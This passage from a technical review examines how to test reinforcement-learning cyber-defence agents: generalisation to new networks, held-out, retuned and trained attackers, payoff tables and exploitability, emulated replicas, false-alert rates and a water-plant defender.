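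Training with a bonus for protecting the servers had the opposite weakness. The share of steps that favoured the servers was 89% with 16 hosts and 87% with 31, but only 6% with 46, so tests that stopped at 31 hosts would have missed the drop.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation means training the agent on many generated networks so that memorising any one of them no longer helps. A generator sets the number of hosts, their types, the links between them and the position of the critical server, usually afresh for each episode.

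An agent's architecture has to be able to learn from varied network layouts. Symes Thompson and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks and transformers either on one fixed layout or on a new layout each episode. The transformers learned about equally well either way. The ordinary neural networks learned well on the fixed layout but struggled on changing ones, because the same input position described a different machine each time. On new computer networks, the researchers tested only policies from randomised training, so their results do not show how much of the transfer came from randomisation and how much from the architecture.

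There is even less evidence on how many training networks are enough. The attack agents trained on five address plans. The Yawning Titan runs lasted ten million steps, which at 100 steps per layout gives about 100,000 layouts, although the paper's text says 10,000 episodes. None of these studies varies only the number of training networks, so they cannot show how quickly the benefit of adding more levels off.

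The training set needs to be at least large enough to include uncommon features. If 10% of networks have a second gateway, for example, a random sample of five has a 59% chance of including none of them, while a sample of 50 has a 0.5% chance. Developers can test whether adding networks improves performance by training agents on 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 networks, with the same total number of steps and several training seeds for each, and plotting their return on held-out networks. If the curve is still rising at 5,000, more networks should help. If it has flattened well below the return of locally trained agents, the architecture or the length of training is the more likely problem.

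Training on more random networks will not prepare an agent for a kind of network that the generator almost never produces. The Yawning Titan study linked each pair of nodes with a probability of 0.1, whereas industrial networks have dense zones with very few links between them. A plant might, for example, have 20 office machines and 20 control machines, with a single link between the two groups. A random 40-node network with the study's link probability has less than a two-in-a-million chance of splitting into two equal halves with at most one link between them. An agent trained on 100,000 such networks would probably never encounter one shaped like the plant's.

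The real network has to resemble networks the generator can produce. Before training, the developer can compare the plant's network with a few thousand generated ones on measures such as the number of hosts, links per host, links between zones and distance from the entry point to the controllers. If the plant's network lies outside the generated range on any measure, the developer needs to change the generator. The map of the plant's network may also be wrong. Sandoval and colleagues found connections in CybORG that did not follow from its configuration file, and real plants have undocumented links too.

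### A test protocol

1. Choose the properties to hold out, based on changes the plant expects. Good candidates are the number of hosts, the mix of host types, the links between zones, the operating systems and the position of the most important controller. Hold out whole ranges, for example by training on 10 to 40 hosts and testing on 60 and 80.
2. Vary one property at a time, then several together. Otherwise nobody can tell which change caused a drop.
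3. Fix the test networks before training starts. Someone outside the development team should generate them, record the seeds and the rules for rejecting unusable layouts, and keep them private. Remove any test network that matches a training network after relabelling.
4. Add the plant's own network, along with versions that include its planned changes and a few plausible mistakes in the map.
5. Repeat the counterfactual test with new addresses, and list the hosts in a new order as well. Each machine's action probabilities should stay the same. This takes minutes and would have exposed the defenders in *Beyond CAGE*.
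6. Freeze the policy. If it adapts to the test network, report the number of practice episodes and do not call the result zero-shot.
7. Run the do-nothing and hand-written baselines on every test network and, where affordable, an agent trained on that network.
8. Use enough networks. If the defender fails on 1% of them, a test on 100 networks has a 37% chance of including no failure, and a test on 300 has a 5% chance.
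9. Run many episodes on each network, since one bad episode may be bad luck. With KEEP's spread of 63 points between episodes, ten episodes on each of 100 equally hard networks would still produce a lowest average about 50 points below the mean. Rerun the worst few networks with new seeds and report the new averages.
10. Report the mean, the worst network and its layout side by side, and show the result for every network in a chart. Give counts of compromised hosts and needless outages as well as returns, because a return based on shares can hide a failure on a large network.
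11. If the developers change the agent after seeing the results, generate new test networks. The old ones have become training data.

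## Testing against attackers the agent was not trained on

A defender that copes with new networks may still fail when the attacker changes, because a scripted attacker is part of the environment it learned. Let b be the attacker's action, ρ(b | s) the probability that its script picks b in state s, and T the simulator's rules for what happens once both sides have chosen. The defender, choosing action a, then faces the transition probabilities

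P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ρ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

The state s includes anything the script remembers. Training data reflect only P, so the defender cannot separate the attacker's habits from the rules of the network. For example, if the intruder in the tank plant always attacks the first tank, a defender can learn to neglect the second, and its return against this intruder will never show the weakness.

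A defender can also score well against fixed scripts by recognising which one it faces. According to Wolk and colleagues, the winner of the first CAGE Challenge trained one PPO policy against the B-line script, another against Meander, and a third to choose between them. In the review by McFadden and colleagues, 36 of the 66 papers did not fully account for changing conditions, most often because they assumed that attackers or other participants behave in a fixed way.

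Three kinds of test can show how much a defender depends on its training attacker:

| Test | Where the attacker comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out script | Someone writes a script that plays no part in training | Performance against a different style of attack |
| Retuned script | The tester changes a familiar script's settings so that it does more damage | Performance against a harsher version of a known attack |
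| Trained attacker | An attacker practises against the finished defender | Part of the damage that a well-prepared opponent could do |

### Swapping one script for another

McFadden and colleagues trained PPO defenders in MiniCAGE against the direct B-line attacker, the exploring Meander attacker or a mixture of the two. They then tested every defender against all three. The table shows average returns with 95% confidence intervals.

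| Trained against | Tested against B-line | Tested against Meander | Tested against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 (−20.9 to −17.2) | −104.1 (−120.7 to −87.6) | −61.4 (−70.5 to −52.3) |
| Meander | −79.0 (−97.2 to −60.9) | −61.0 (−74.7 to −47.3) | −70.2 (−83.5 to −56.9) |
| Mixture | −40.2 (−47.1 to −33.4) | −79.2 (−86.5 to −71.9) | −60.2 (−65.8 to −54.7) |

The defender trained against B-line loses 85 more points against Meander than against B-line. About half of the difference is because Meander is harder to stop, since even the defender trained against Meander loses 61.0 points. The other 43 points are due to training against B-line instead of Meander.

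The defender trained on the mixture clearly beats the B-line specialist against Meander and the Meander specialist against B-line. McFadden and colleagues write that it also outperforms both specialists in the mixed test, but there it scores −60.2 and the B-line specialist −61.4, with intervals that overlap almost completely. Its worst result (−79.2) is also no better than the Meander specialist's (−79.0). Because it had trained against both scripts, none of its three scores measures its performance against an unfamiliar attacker.

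An earlier experiment did test defenders against attackers they were not trained on. In *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, Nyberg and Johnson (2023) trained defenders against four scripts that search a small attack graph in different ways, and against a random mixture of the four. The defender trained against the breadth-first script, which finishes each level of the graph before going deeper, had the best score against its own attacker but did significantly worse against the others. The defender trained against the depth-first script scored poorly against its own attacker and much better against the others. Choosing a defender by its score against its training attacker would therefore have selected the one that transferred worst.

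Averaged over all attackers, training on the mixture was not significantly better than training on any single script except breadth-first. Nyberg and Johnson point out that a simple rule, which turns on a defence when an alert appears behind it, also generalises across attackers, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker behaves. The episodes averaged only nine steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about long intrusions.

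### Retuning a script to do more damage

In their audit of CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues kept the stock attacker's list of actions and changed how often it uses them. The new version, which they call Wrecker, gains full control of machines sooner, returns more often to machines it already controls, and spends less time exploring and more time disrupting services. Both reference defenders faced the two attackers on the same 100 scenarios:

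| Defender | Stock attacker | Wrecker | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −1,115.65 | 6.0 times |
| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −842.76 | 6.2 times |

Rice and colleagues set Wrecker's probabilities by hand, without search or training, so a test like this takes little effort. Some of the sixfold increase in loss may be unavoidable rather than the result of defenders responding badly, because Wrecker would do more damage to almost any network. To find out how much, a tester needs the scores of a hand-written rule, an undefended network and, ideally, a defender retrained against Wrecker.

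The attacker also affects how much other design choices seem to matter. When a supervisory rule overrode KEEP, holding its orders until the agent was free gained 25.3 points against the stock attacker and 172.7 against Wrecker. Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP against five attackers with settings between those two attackers' settings. A series like this can show whether performance declines gradually or collapses at some point.

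### Training an attacker against the defender

In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) train a separate attacker for each finished defender. One language model summarises logs of earlier attacks, a second plans a strategy, and a third turns the plan into a program that runs for a whole episode in the simulator. They train only the planner, which has 7 billion parameters. The planner is rewarded according to how far the attack gets and can't see the simulator's hidden state. For comparison, they also train ordinary PPO attackers. The table shows the defenders' average returns in CAGE 4, from 500 episodes and three runs per attacker.

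| Defender | Stock attacker | PPO attacker | Trident | Trident's damage relative to stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based | −202 | −311 | −2,084 | 10.3 times |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −272 | −850 | 6.4 times |
| H-MARL with a learned coordinator | −941 | −315 | −2,242 | 2.4 times |
| Separate PPO agents | −171 | −262 | −1,717 | 10.0 times |

Masukawa and colleagues summarise these results as an average performance loss of 628%. That figure depends heavily on how well each defender did at the start. H-MARL with a learned coordinator has the smallest percentage increase in losses because it was already losing 941 points, yet it ends with the largest loss of the four. In Cyberwheel, where returns can be positive, Trident reduced the defender's return from 4,575 to 36. The ordinary PPO attacker reduced it slightly further, to −66, so the more elaborate method was not always stronger.

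The researchers conclude that learned defenders are brittle. The evidence for serious losses is good, but it is less clear that the learned policies cause them, because the main comparison includes neither a hand-written defender nor an undefended network. Against H-MARL Expert, Wrecker did almost exactly as much damage as Trident (−843 and −850), although it had not been trained against that defender. The two attackers are not fully independent, because Rice and colleagues specified Wrecker in Trident's format. Against KEEP, the graph-based defender, Trident did nearly twice as much damage as Wrecker, which suggests that training against a particular target can matter a great deal.

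When an attacker trained against one defender does heavy damage to it, the attacker may have found a weakness in that defender's policy or may just be stronger. Testers can find out which by running the same attacker against several other defenders. It is probably just stronger if it does heavy damage to all of them, but if it hurts only its original target, it has found a weakness in that policy.

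Training an attacker does not always expose a weakness. In *Two Can Play That Game*, Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested a defender that decides how to inspect security alerts so that the queue does not grow too long. They trained an attacker to generate the most troublesome alerts and were surprised to find the defender quite robust. This may be partly because managing a queue is a narrower task than responding to an intrusion.

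### Payoff tables and the double-oracle method

A defender retrained against a new attacker may become weak against an old one. The double-oracle method deals with this by keeping every policy that either side has produced:

1. Start with a few defenders and a few attackers.
2. Run every pairing in the simulator and enter the average results in a payoff table.
3. Solve the table for an equilibrium, a pair of mixtures from which neither side can gain by switching to another policy in the table.
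4. Train a new defender against the attackers' mixture and a new attacker against the defenders' mixture. Each is a best response, meaning the policy that does best against that mixture.
5. Add both to the table and repeat until neither side improves.

The MiniCAGE results can serve as a small payoff table. Its entries are the two specialist defenders' losses, rounded to whole points. In this example, the attacker is assumed to gain whatever the defender loses.

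| Defender | B-line attacks | Meander attacks | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line specialist | 19 | 104 | 104 |
| Meander specialist | 79 | 61 | 79 |

Suppose the operator picks a specialist at random before each episode, choosing the B-line specialist with probability p. The best p makes the expected loss the same against both attackers:

19p + 79(1 − p) = 104p + 61(1 − p)

This gives p = 18/103, or about 17%, and an expected loss of 68.5 whichever script attacks. The same calculation for the attacker gives a mixture of 42% B-line and 58% Meander. Random selection therefore has a better worst case than either specialist or the defender trained on both scripts, which lost 79.2 to Meander. The confidence intervals are wide enough that these figures could change noticeably. A plant would also have to inspect and approve two policies instead of one.

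Exploitability measures how much an attacker could gain by changing its strategy. If L is the defender's expected loss, p the defenders' mixture and q the attackers' current mixture, then

exploitability = max over all attackers a of L(p, a) − L(p, q)

In the example, exploitability is zero as long as B-line and Meander are the only possible attackers. Suppose training then produces a third attacker against which the defenders' mixture loses 90 points. The attacker's side gains 90 − 68.5 = 21.5 points by switching to it, so exploitability is at least 21.5. The tester adds the new attacker as a third column and solves the table again.

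Real attackers and defenders often value the same outcome differently. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) therefore keeps a separate payoff table for each side and defines exploitability as the larger of the two sides' possible gains. A report should also give the defender's loss, because a defender that loses 1,000 points to every attacker has an exploitability of zero.

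Filling in the table takes the most time. With 20 policies on each side there are 400 pairings, and running 100 episodes of each in sequence would take about ten days at KEEP's speed. Lanier and colleagues save time by simulating mainly the pairings that matter to the equilibrium and predicting the rest from earlier results. This works because errors in an attacker's column affect the defender's regret only in proportion to how often the equilibrium uses that attacker. On three synthetic games, their error bounds were four to six times tighter than the standard one. The bounds cover errors in the table but not attackers missing from it.

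### Why a trained attacker gives only a lower bound

True exploitability depends on the best possible attacker, while training finds one attacker, â, which may be far from the best. For any defender d,

max over a of L(d, a) ≥ L(d, â)

A trained attacker that does serious damage proves that the defender has a problem, but an attacker may fail only because it was poorly trained. The double-oracle method has the same weakness because it reaches an equilibrium of the full game only if every best response is exact. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) calls exact best responses intractable in large network games and approximates them with deep reinforcement learning.

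In the Trident results, the PPO attacker did only a third as much damage to H-MARL with a learned coordinator as the stock script did. The same defender lost 1,301 more points against Trident than against the stock script, a weakness that a tester using only the PPO attacker would have missed.

A negative exploitability estimate is another warning sign. *AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024) reports that adversarial training in CAGE 2 reduced a defender's exploitability from 39.52 to −12.50, and describes the attacker as unable to win. True exploitability can't be negative, because an attacker can always keep its current strategy and gain nothing. The negative estimate therefore means that the newly trained attacker did worse than the existing ones. The defender may well have improved, but the search for a stronger attacker was too weak to show how exploitable it still was.

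Using several training methods makes the bound more informative. *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025) extends the double-oracle method so that each side can use more than one training method. Testers can also plot the damage against the amount of attacker training. If damage is still rising when training stops, a longer run would probably find a more damaging attack. To check the search, testers can give a defender a deliberate flaw and see whether the attacker finds it. They also need to rerun the strongest attacker with new seeds, as they do with the worst test networks.

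### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

Real attackers now adapt faster than the benchmark scripts. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice from 5 December, reports AI-enabled campaigns across several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. (Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) explains that a US executive order prescribes the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence.) The notice lists fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered credentials as typical signs. By contrast, the CAGE 2 scripts tend to repeat an exploit that has just failed.

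AI-driven attacks do not seem to rely on new techniques. In Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reports a marked rise since September but says that none of the weaknesses involved are new. The attackers have become faster, cheaper and more persistent. A simulator's existing list of exploits may therefore be adequate for now, even if the simulated attackers use them too slowly and predictably.

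The evidence about industrial systems comes from a laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models tested by the consultancy Booz Allen met every objective in eight OT scenarios and adapted when blocked. They got from a compromised perimeter to the control network in just over 16 minutes, which would be about 32 steps in a simulator with 30-second steps. In a simulator with hourly steps, the attack would be over before the defender's second decision.

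Trident does not fully represent such an attacker either. Its language model writes one program before the episode and can't rewrite it during the attack. A current set of test attackers should include:

1. No attacker, with normal user activity, to count needless responses.
2. The training scripts, as a reference, and several held-out scripts with different goals and routes.
3. Retuned scripts in a graded series, including one that does maximum damage, one that waits for weeks and one that takes several actions for each of the defender's.
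4. An attacker that changes its approach after a failure and uses credentials it finds on the way.
5. Attackers trained against the frozen defender by at least two methods, with several training seeds each. The report should give the training budget, because a failed attack means little without it.
6. A current language-model agent that chooses its actions during the episode, confined to an isolated simulator or test network. Its name, version and date belong in the results, since a test with last year's model will soon understate the threat.
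7. An attacker that tries to provoke the defender into interrupting the service itself. In a plant, needless resets could do as much harm as the intrusion.

The same rules on secrecy, reporting and replacement after use apply to these attackers as to test networks. Attackers trained against a plant's own defender also need secure storage, because a real intruder could use them.

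## Testing on emulated networks and industrial equipment

An emulated network exposes a defender to delays, to alerts set off by ordinary staff, and to commands that fail. In a simulator, a command to shut down a machine works, but when Nyberg and colleagues sent such commands to virtual machines, some never ran because a message queue was full. Emulation is also slow because it runs in real time. Each two-hour test needs another half hour beforehand for the machines to settle, so the 134 episodes in this study represent about 14 days of running time.

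### The procedure

Both of the main studies, which come from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, train in a simulator and test on an emulated network. The procedure has five steps:

1. Build the replica. It needs the real network's layout, operating systems, services and monitoring tools, and a saved snapshot so that every episode starts from the same state. It also needs software that imitates staff. Hicks and colleagues consider simulated users as important as simulated attackers.
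2. Translate real alerts into the agent's inputs. Monitoring tools produce thousands of kinds of log entry, while the agent may expect a short list of attack stages.
3. Translate the agent's actions into real commands, and check that each command took effect.
4. Run the replica without an attacker and count the alerts. All of them are false.
5. Train the policy in a simulator, using the measured error rates. Then freeze it and test it on the replica without retraining.

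Many of the problems that Nyberg and colleagues report came from steps 2 and 3. Their first command for isolating a machine also cut off its connection to the monitoring server, so the defender could no longer see what happened there. They dropped a command for deleting compromised user accounts because the attacker usually took over the administrator's account, and deleting that account broke the machine. The simulated staff could at first turn on computers, and they kept restarting the ones the defender had shut down.

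In the most dangerous fault, the attack tool stopped working properly for a number of runs, and the researchers credited the defenders with blocking the attacks. They noticed only when a defender that does nothing also did very well. From then on, they began each day with an undefended run to confirm that the attacks still worked. Any test on a replica should include such runs throughout, because an attack tool can fail halfway through a study.

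### Measuring false alerts

The cyber range used the monitoring system Wazuh, with its default detection rules and 586 more from a public collection. The researchers recorded a week of attacks and normal activity, then assigned the alerts by hand to 11 attack steps, such as an attempt to connect to an application. To avoid missing attacks, they assigned most of the alerts they saw, whatever their cause, which raises the number of false alerts.

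With no attacker and no simulated staff, each attack step had an average 1.7% chance of being falsely reported in any 30-second period. These false alerts came from ordinary background software such as Windows Defender and the mail server. Adding the simulated staff raised the average to 3.3%, the rate used for the earlier estimate of about a thousand false alerts a day.

A low rate per period can still make most alerts false. Suppose the attacker performs a certain step in one period out of 1,000, and that the step triggers its alert 90% of the time. With a false-alert rate of 3.3%, the chance that a given alert is real is

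0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.033) ≈ 2.7%

A second alert of another type, with the same error rates, raises the chance to about 43% if the two types are independent. A good defender should therefore combine evidence instead of reacting to each alert separately. But one administrator's session can set off both alerts, and then the second adds much less information.

In the attacker-free run, estimating a false-alert rate of 3.3% to within half a percentage point takes about 4,900 periods, or 41 hours, if the periods are independent. False alerts tend to cluster, so the run needs to be longer than that, and it should include backups, updates and month-end work.

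Measuring missed alerts requires a separate test that compares the attacker's own log with the alerts the defender received. Nyberg and colleagues did not estimate how often alerts were missed, but they found that one attack step, an attempt to reach other subnets, never matched an alert during the evaluation. The machine where the attacker started was also missing its monitoring software by mistake, so the defender could not see or evict the attacker there.

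### Two-hour attacks on 37 virtual machines

The test network imitates the office network of an organisation that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and stores salary records, and it has no industrial controllers. Its 37 virtual machines run in Crate, a cyber range built by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Simulated staff exchange emails, open files and use internal websites, and an administrator occasionally logs in to machines remotely.

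An automated attack tool called Lore tries to take over machines. In its "guided" setting, it ignores machines that are off the fastest route to the payroll server. In its "exploratory" setting, it chooses targets more randomly and has more actions available. The defender can shut down a machine or block its traffic to other subnets, but it cannot undo either action, so it keeps losing points for a mistake until the episode ends.

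The study compares four automated defenders. One does nothing, and another follows a simple rule of applying a defence to any machine with an alert. The other two are learned policies that take a graph of the network as input and were trained on two million simulated steps. One was trained with perfect alerts, the other with a 1% rate of false alerts and a 1% rate of missed alerts for each attack step. Five people with experience in log analysis did the same task, three against the guided attacker and two against the exploratory one.

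The table shows the average results with simulated staff present. The return is the negative sum of the attack cost and the defence cost. The last column is explained below.

| Attacker | Defender | Return | Attack cost | Defence cost | Break-even multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Do nothing | −10,875 | 10,875 | 0 | – |
| Exploratory | Simple rule | −12,157 | 2,050 | 10,107 | 1.15 |
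| Exploratory | Learned, perfect alerts | −14,270 | 1,815 | 12,456 | 1.37 |
| Exploratory | Learned, noisy alerts | −8,597 | 3,032 | 5,565 | 0.71 |
| Exploratory | People | −2,875 | 1,806 | 1,069 | 0.12 |
| Guided | Do nothing | −2,883 | 2,883 | 0 | – |
| Guided | Simple rule | −9,525 | 1,479 | 8,046 | 5.7 |
| Guided | Learned, perfect alerts | −13,205 | 1,435 | 11,770 | 8.1 |
| Guided | Learned, noisy alerts | −5,812 | 1,655 | 4,157 | 3.4 |
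| Guided | People | −2,956 | 2,141 | 815 | 1.1 |

The defender trained on noisy alerts did better than the simple rule against both attackers. It also did better than doing nothing against the exploratory attacker, but against the guided attacker it lost twice as many points as doing nothing. The defender trained on perfect alerts did worse than the rule against both attackers, with or without staff, although the paper's abstract describes the learned agents in general as more efficient than the rule.

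The noise-trained defender's advantage over doing nothing is also uncertain. Its returns against the exploratory attacker had a standard deviation of 4,745, because it sometimes let the attacker into the office computers. If the episodes were spread evenly over the conditions, each average comes from about eight episodes, and the 95% confidence interval for the 2,278-point advantage runs from roughly −1,700 to 6,300. Confirming an advantage of that size with 80% power would take about 35 episodes per defender, or a week of running time for both.

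### How outage costs decide the result

An outside party involved in designing the scenario rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. In every 30-second step, a compromised machine costs the sum of its first two ratings. A machine that the defender has shut down costs its availability rating, and a blocked machine costs half of that. Some of the resulting costs are:

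| Machine | Compromised | Shut down | Blocked | Chance of compromise above which blocking pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office computer or payroll server | 7 | 5 | 2.5 | 36% |
| File server | 4 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Mail server | 7 | 3 | 1.5 | 21% |
| Web server | 5 | 2 | 1 | 20% |

The thresholds in the last column are the cost of blocking divided by the cost of a compromise. They assume that blocking works, and they would be lower if they accounted for the attacker's spread to other machines. Even so, a 2.7% chance that a single alert is real is far too low to justify a block.

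The penalties also explain why doing nothing was so hard to beat against the guided attacker. An undefended network lost 2,883 points over 240 steps, or about 12 per step, which is less than the penalty for two compromised office computers. Shutting down three office computers at the start would lose 15 points per step, so a defender that did this would score worse than no defence even if it stopped the attack completely. A longer test might change the ranking. The researchers chose two hours because an unopposed attacker needs about that long to reach its goals, so the score excludes most of what would happen afterwards.

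False alerts caused most of the damage done by the learned defenders. Adding simulated staff raised the noise-trained defender's defence cost against the guided attacker from 1,541 to 4,157, while its attack cost barely changed, from 1,673 to 1,655. Nearly all of the extra loss therefore came from additional shutdowns and blocks. This defender had trained with a false-alert rate of 1%, less than a third of the measured 3.3%. An obvious next experiment is to train with the measured rate, preferably with alerts that cluster as they do on the replica.

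An operator might consider a break-in much worse than these ratings imply. If attack costs are multiplied by w, a defender is better than doing nothing when

w > D / (N − A)

where D is its defence cost, A is its attack cost and N is the attack cost with no defence. For the noise-trained defender against the guided attacker, this is 4,157 / (2,883 − 1,655), or 3.4, the value in the results table. An operator who considers break-ins four times as costly as the study does would want this defender in both cases. One who uses the study's own weights would want it only against the exploratory attacker, and nobody knows in advance which attacker will come.

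Nyberg and colleagues do a similar calculation with a weight α from 0 to 1, but the meanings of 0 and 1 in their formula are the reverse of those in their description. The multiples here come directly from the costs in their results table. They estimate that attack costs would have to be about 30% higher against the guided attacker, which roughly fits the multiple of 1.25 in the runs without staff but doesn't fit the runs with staff.

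### Why people did better

The human operators had defence costs of 815 and 1,069, far below those of any automated defender that took action. They recognised more of the false alerts and left the flagged machines running. Their attack costs were similar to the learned defenders', so they gave up little protection.

The comparison is small, with one score per person. Against the guided attacker, the three scores ranged from −2,372 to −3,497, and their average was slightly worse than doing nothing. Against the exploratory attacker, the two scores were −2,617 and −3,133, and both were better than the automated averages by a margin unlikely to be due to chance.

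People's advantage may have come partly from better information. They could read the original log entries on the Wazuh dashboard, while the learned defenders received only the 11 attack steps. A person can recognise activity as harmless when the entry names the administrator's usual maintenance tool, but the translation removes that detail. Giving people only the translated alerts would show how much of their advantage comes from judgement and how much from the extra detail.

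### A water plant observed through six packet counts

Le and Stadler test the defender for the plant with two water tanks. Their replica uses containers for the operator screens, engineering workstation, PLCs and tanks, and the machines communicate through Modbus, a common industrial protocol. The PLCs run real control software, but programs simulate the tanks and the replica has no physical equipment.

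Every 30 seconds, the defender receives six numbers. One counts the packets passing between subnets. Three count the traffic between each supervisory computer and the office network, and two count the traffic between each PLC and the supervisory subnet. Normal work also changes these numbers, because operator screens regularly read the PLCs and engineers send commands at random times.

The researchers ran the replica for 40,000 periods, or about 14 days, to measure how attacks affect the counts. They measured only how the counts depend on the attacker's current action. Ideally they would have measured the counts for each of the 52,500 combinations of system state and defender action, but at about 2,000 measurements each, that would have taken roughly a century.

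Because of this simplification, resetting a computer does not affect the simulated counts, although a restart would change real traffic. It also means that an intruder who waits quietly on the workstation produces the same counts as a network with no intruder, so the defender can only infer the intruder's presence from earlier evidence and assumptions about how attackers behave.

### One belief update

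The best of the three learned defenders acts on an estimate of the plant's state, which a particle filter represents as 500 guesses. At each time step, the filter advances every guess using a model of the attacker and the plant, gives more weight to guesses that fit the new packet counts, and draws 500 new guesses in proportion to the weights.

This example uses invented probabilities and covers only the engineering workstation. At first, the workstation is untouched in 400 guesses and has been scanned by an intruder in 100. In the model, an intruder who has scanned the workstation tries to break in next and succeeds half the time. Traffic to the workstation then jumps, which has a 30% chance of happening during a break-in attempt and a 5% chance otherwise.

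| State of the workstation | Belief before | After moving the guesses | Chance of the jump | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 80% | 80% | 0.05 | 0.040 | 40% |
| Scanned | 20% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.030 | 30% |
| Broken into | 0% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.030 | 30% |

The products add up to 0.100, and dividing each by this total gives the new belief. Of the 500 new guesses, about 200 will be "untouched", 150 "scanned" and 150 "broken into".

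The result depends heavily on the attacker model. If the model instead assumes that an intruder who has scanned the workstation has a 90% chance of attacking an operator screen next, the probability of a break-in is about 5% instead of 30%, given the same starting belief and the same jump in traffic. In the three-step example at the start, the defender should reset the workstation when this probability is above about 12%. The defender would therefore reset it under the original model but wait under this one.

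Le and Stadler build the attacker's strategy into the model that the filter uses to move its guesses forward. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the best-performing defender therefore has a description of its attacker. A real plant would not have that description. A fair test would give the filter a model of one attacker and then attack with another, or with one that pauses for random periods. An attack technique missing from the model is a worse problem, because none of the 500 guesses can represent it.

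### How close it came to full visibility

Le and Stadler trained the defenders in simulation and then tested each on the replica against three attackers. One takes the shortest route to the tanks, one explores first, and one avoids recently reset machines. Each pairing ran for 20 episodes of 100 steps, which took about 17 hours.

The belief-tracking defender performed better than two defenders that read packet counts directly, and nearly as well as one that could see the true state and the attacker's actions. Its results on the replica differed from those in simulation, as the researchers expected because their model was approximate. In simulation, the defender that read only the latest counts tended to do better than the one that read the last four, so adding raw history did not provide the benefit of belief tracking.

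This is good evidence that packet counts can be enough to guide a response when the defender knows how the attacker behaves. The evidence that reinforcement learning was needed is weaker. In simulation, the learned defender also beat a hand-written rule that uses the belief to calculate the expected penalty for each machine's condition and resets the machine if that penalty is above a threshold. But the paper bases the thresholds on the penalty for a reset, which is 2 for a computer, while the penalty for a computer that the intruder has broken into is only 1.5 per step. With a threshold of 2, the rule does not reset a computer even when a break-in is certain, and does so only once the intruder has probably learned how to control the tanks. A lower threshold would make the comparison fairer. The results on the replica do not include the rule.

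Pogorelec suggests a more modest use of the same work, a console that shows operators the probability that each machine has been compromised. The console would need the belief tracker but no reinforcement learning, and a person would decide whether to reset anything. It would still depend on the attacker model.

Le and Stadler did not test generalisation or operational safety. In their model, resets take effect immediately and carry a fixed cost. A real tank could be half full with a valve open when its controller restarts, and the cost would depend on what the valve does next.

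### Moving policies from one environment to another

A policy trained in a simulator can fail on a replica simply because the two environments describe the same situation differently. To study this problem, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, train an attack agent's policy in the simulator Cyberwheel and run it without retraining in another simulator, NetSecGame. Hand-written code translates each simulator's observations into shared stages of an attack, and the policy's choices back into actions. Another method adds an encoder, a small neural network trained to make observations from the two simulators look alike.

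| Method | Win rate in Cyberwheel | Win rate in NetSecGame | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and actions matched by position | 21.7% | 13.5% | 8.2 |
| Hand-written translation | 99.1% | 47.4% | 51.7 |
| Translation and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% | 15.3 |

The gap between the attacker's win rates in Cyberwheel and NetSecGame shrank from 51.7 to 15.3 points because the policy got much worse in Cyberwheel, where its win rate fell from 99.1% to 60.5%. In NetSecGame, the win rate stayed near 46% with either method. Saika and colleagues present this 70% reduction as evidence that the encoder's representation holds across simulators, but the crudest method has the smallest gap of all and is the worst attacker in both simulators. For an operator, the score in the target environment matters more than the gap.

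The encoder did help in CyberBattleSim, which differs more from Cyberwheel. The translated policy won none of its episodes without the encoder and all 20 with it. That result is compatible with a true win rate as low as about 86%, and all 20 wins came from one type of network, a chain of machines. The encoder also needs sample observations from the target, collected while an agent acts at random. A defender for a plant would have to get these samples from a replica or from passive monitoring.

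There is less evidence on emulation. Saika and colleagues compare how often transferred policies use each of five types of action with how often a reference policy uses them on virtual machines. They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the proportions are identical. The divergence was 0.085 and 0.087 for two transferred policies and 0.111 for an untransferred one. A low divergence is weak evidence of success, because an agent that took the right actions in the wrong order, or on the wrong machines, could have a divergence of zero. The researchers leave full tests on emulated networks to future work and cite mismatched software versions and delayed feedback as obstacles.

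Du and Kiekintveld cite an older result from the developers of CybORG, who found that policies trained in their simulator succeeded 66% of the time on the matching emulator. One way to keep the two environments consistent is to generate the simulator from the emulator. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called CyGIL that does this automatically. It cut training from days to minutes in preliminary experiments and allowed the trained agents to be moved back to the emulator.

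### Training on the replica itself

Du and Kiekintveld avoid the transfer by training on their eight-host network from the start. At one decision every five seconds, their agent can make at most about 52,000 decisions on the network in three days, around 1% of the steps used for the water-tank defender. It therefore learns a model of the network from its experience and does most of its training inside that model. The model separately represents the effects of the defender's actions, staff activity and the type of attacker, so the agent is less likely to mistake an administrator's work for an intruder's.

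With the same computing budget, the agent lost about half as many points as Rainbow and IQN, two standard methods that do not learn a model of the environment. Such methods usually need millions of steps, so the result shows that the agent makes better use of scarce data, but not that training on a replica beats training in a simulator.

Training this way in a working plant would be too disruptive. As a compromise, Nyberg and colleagues suggest training the policy in a simulator first, then refining it with data from the target network.

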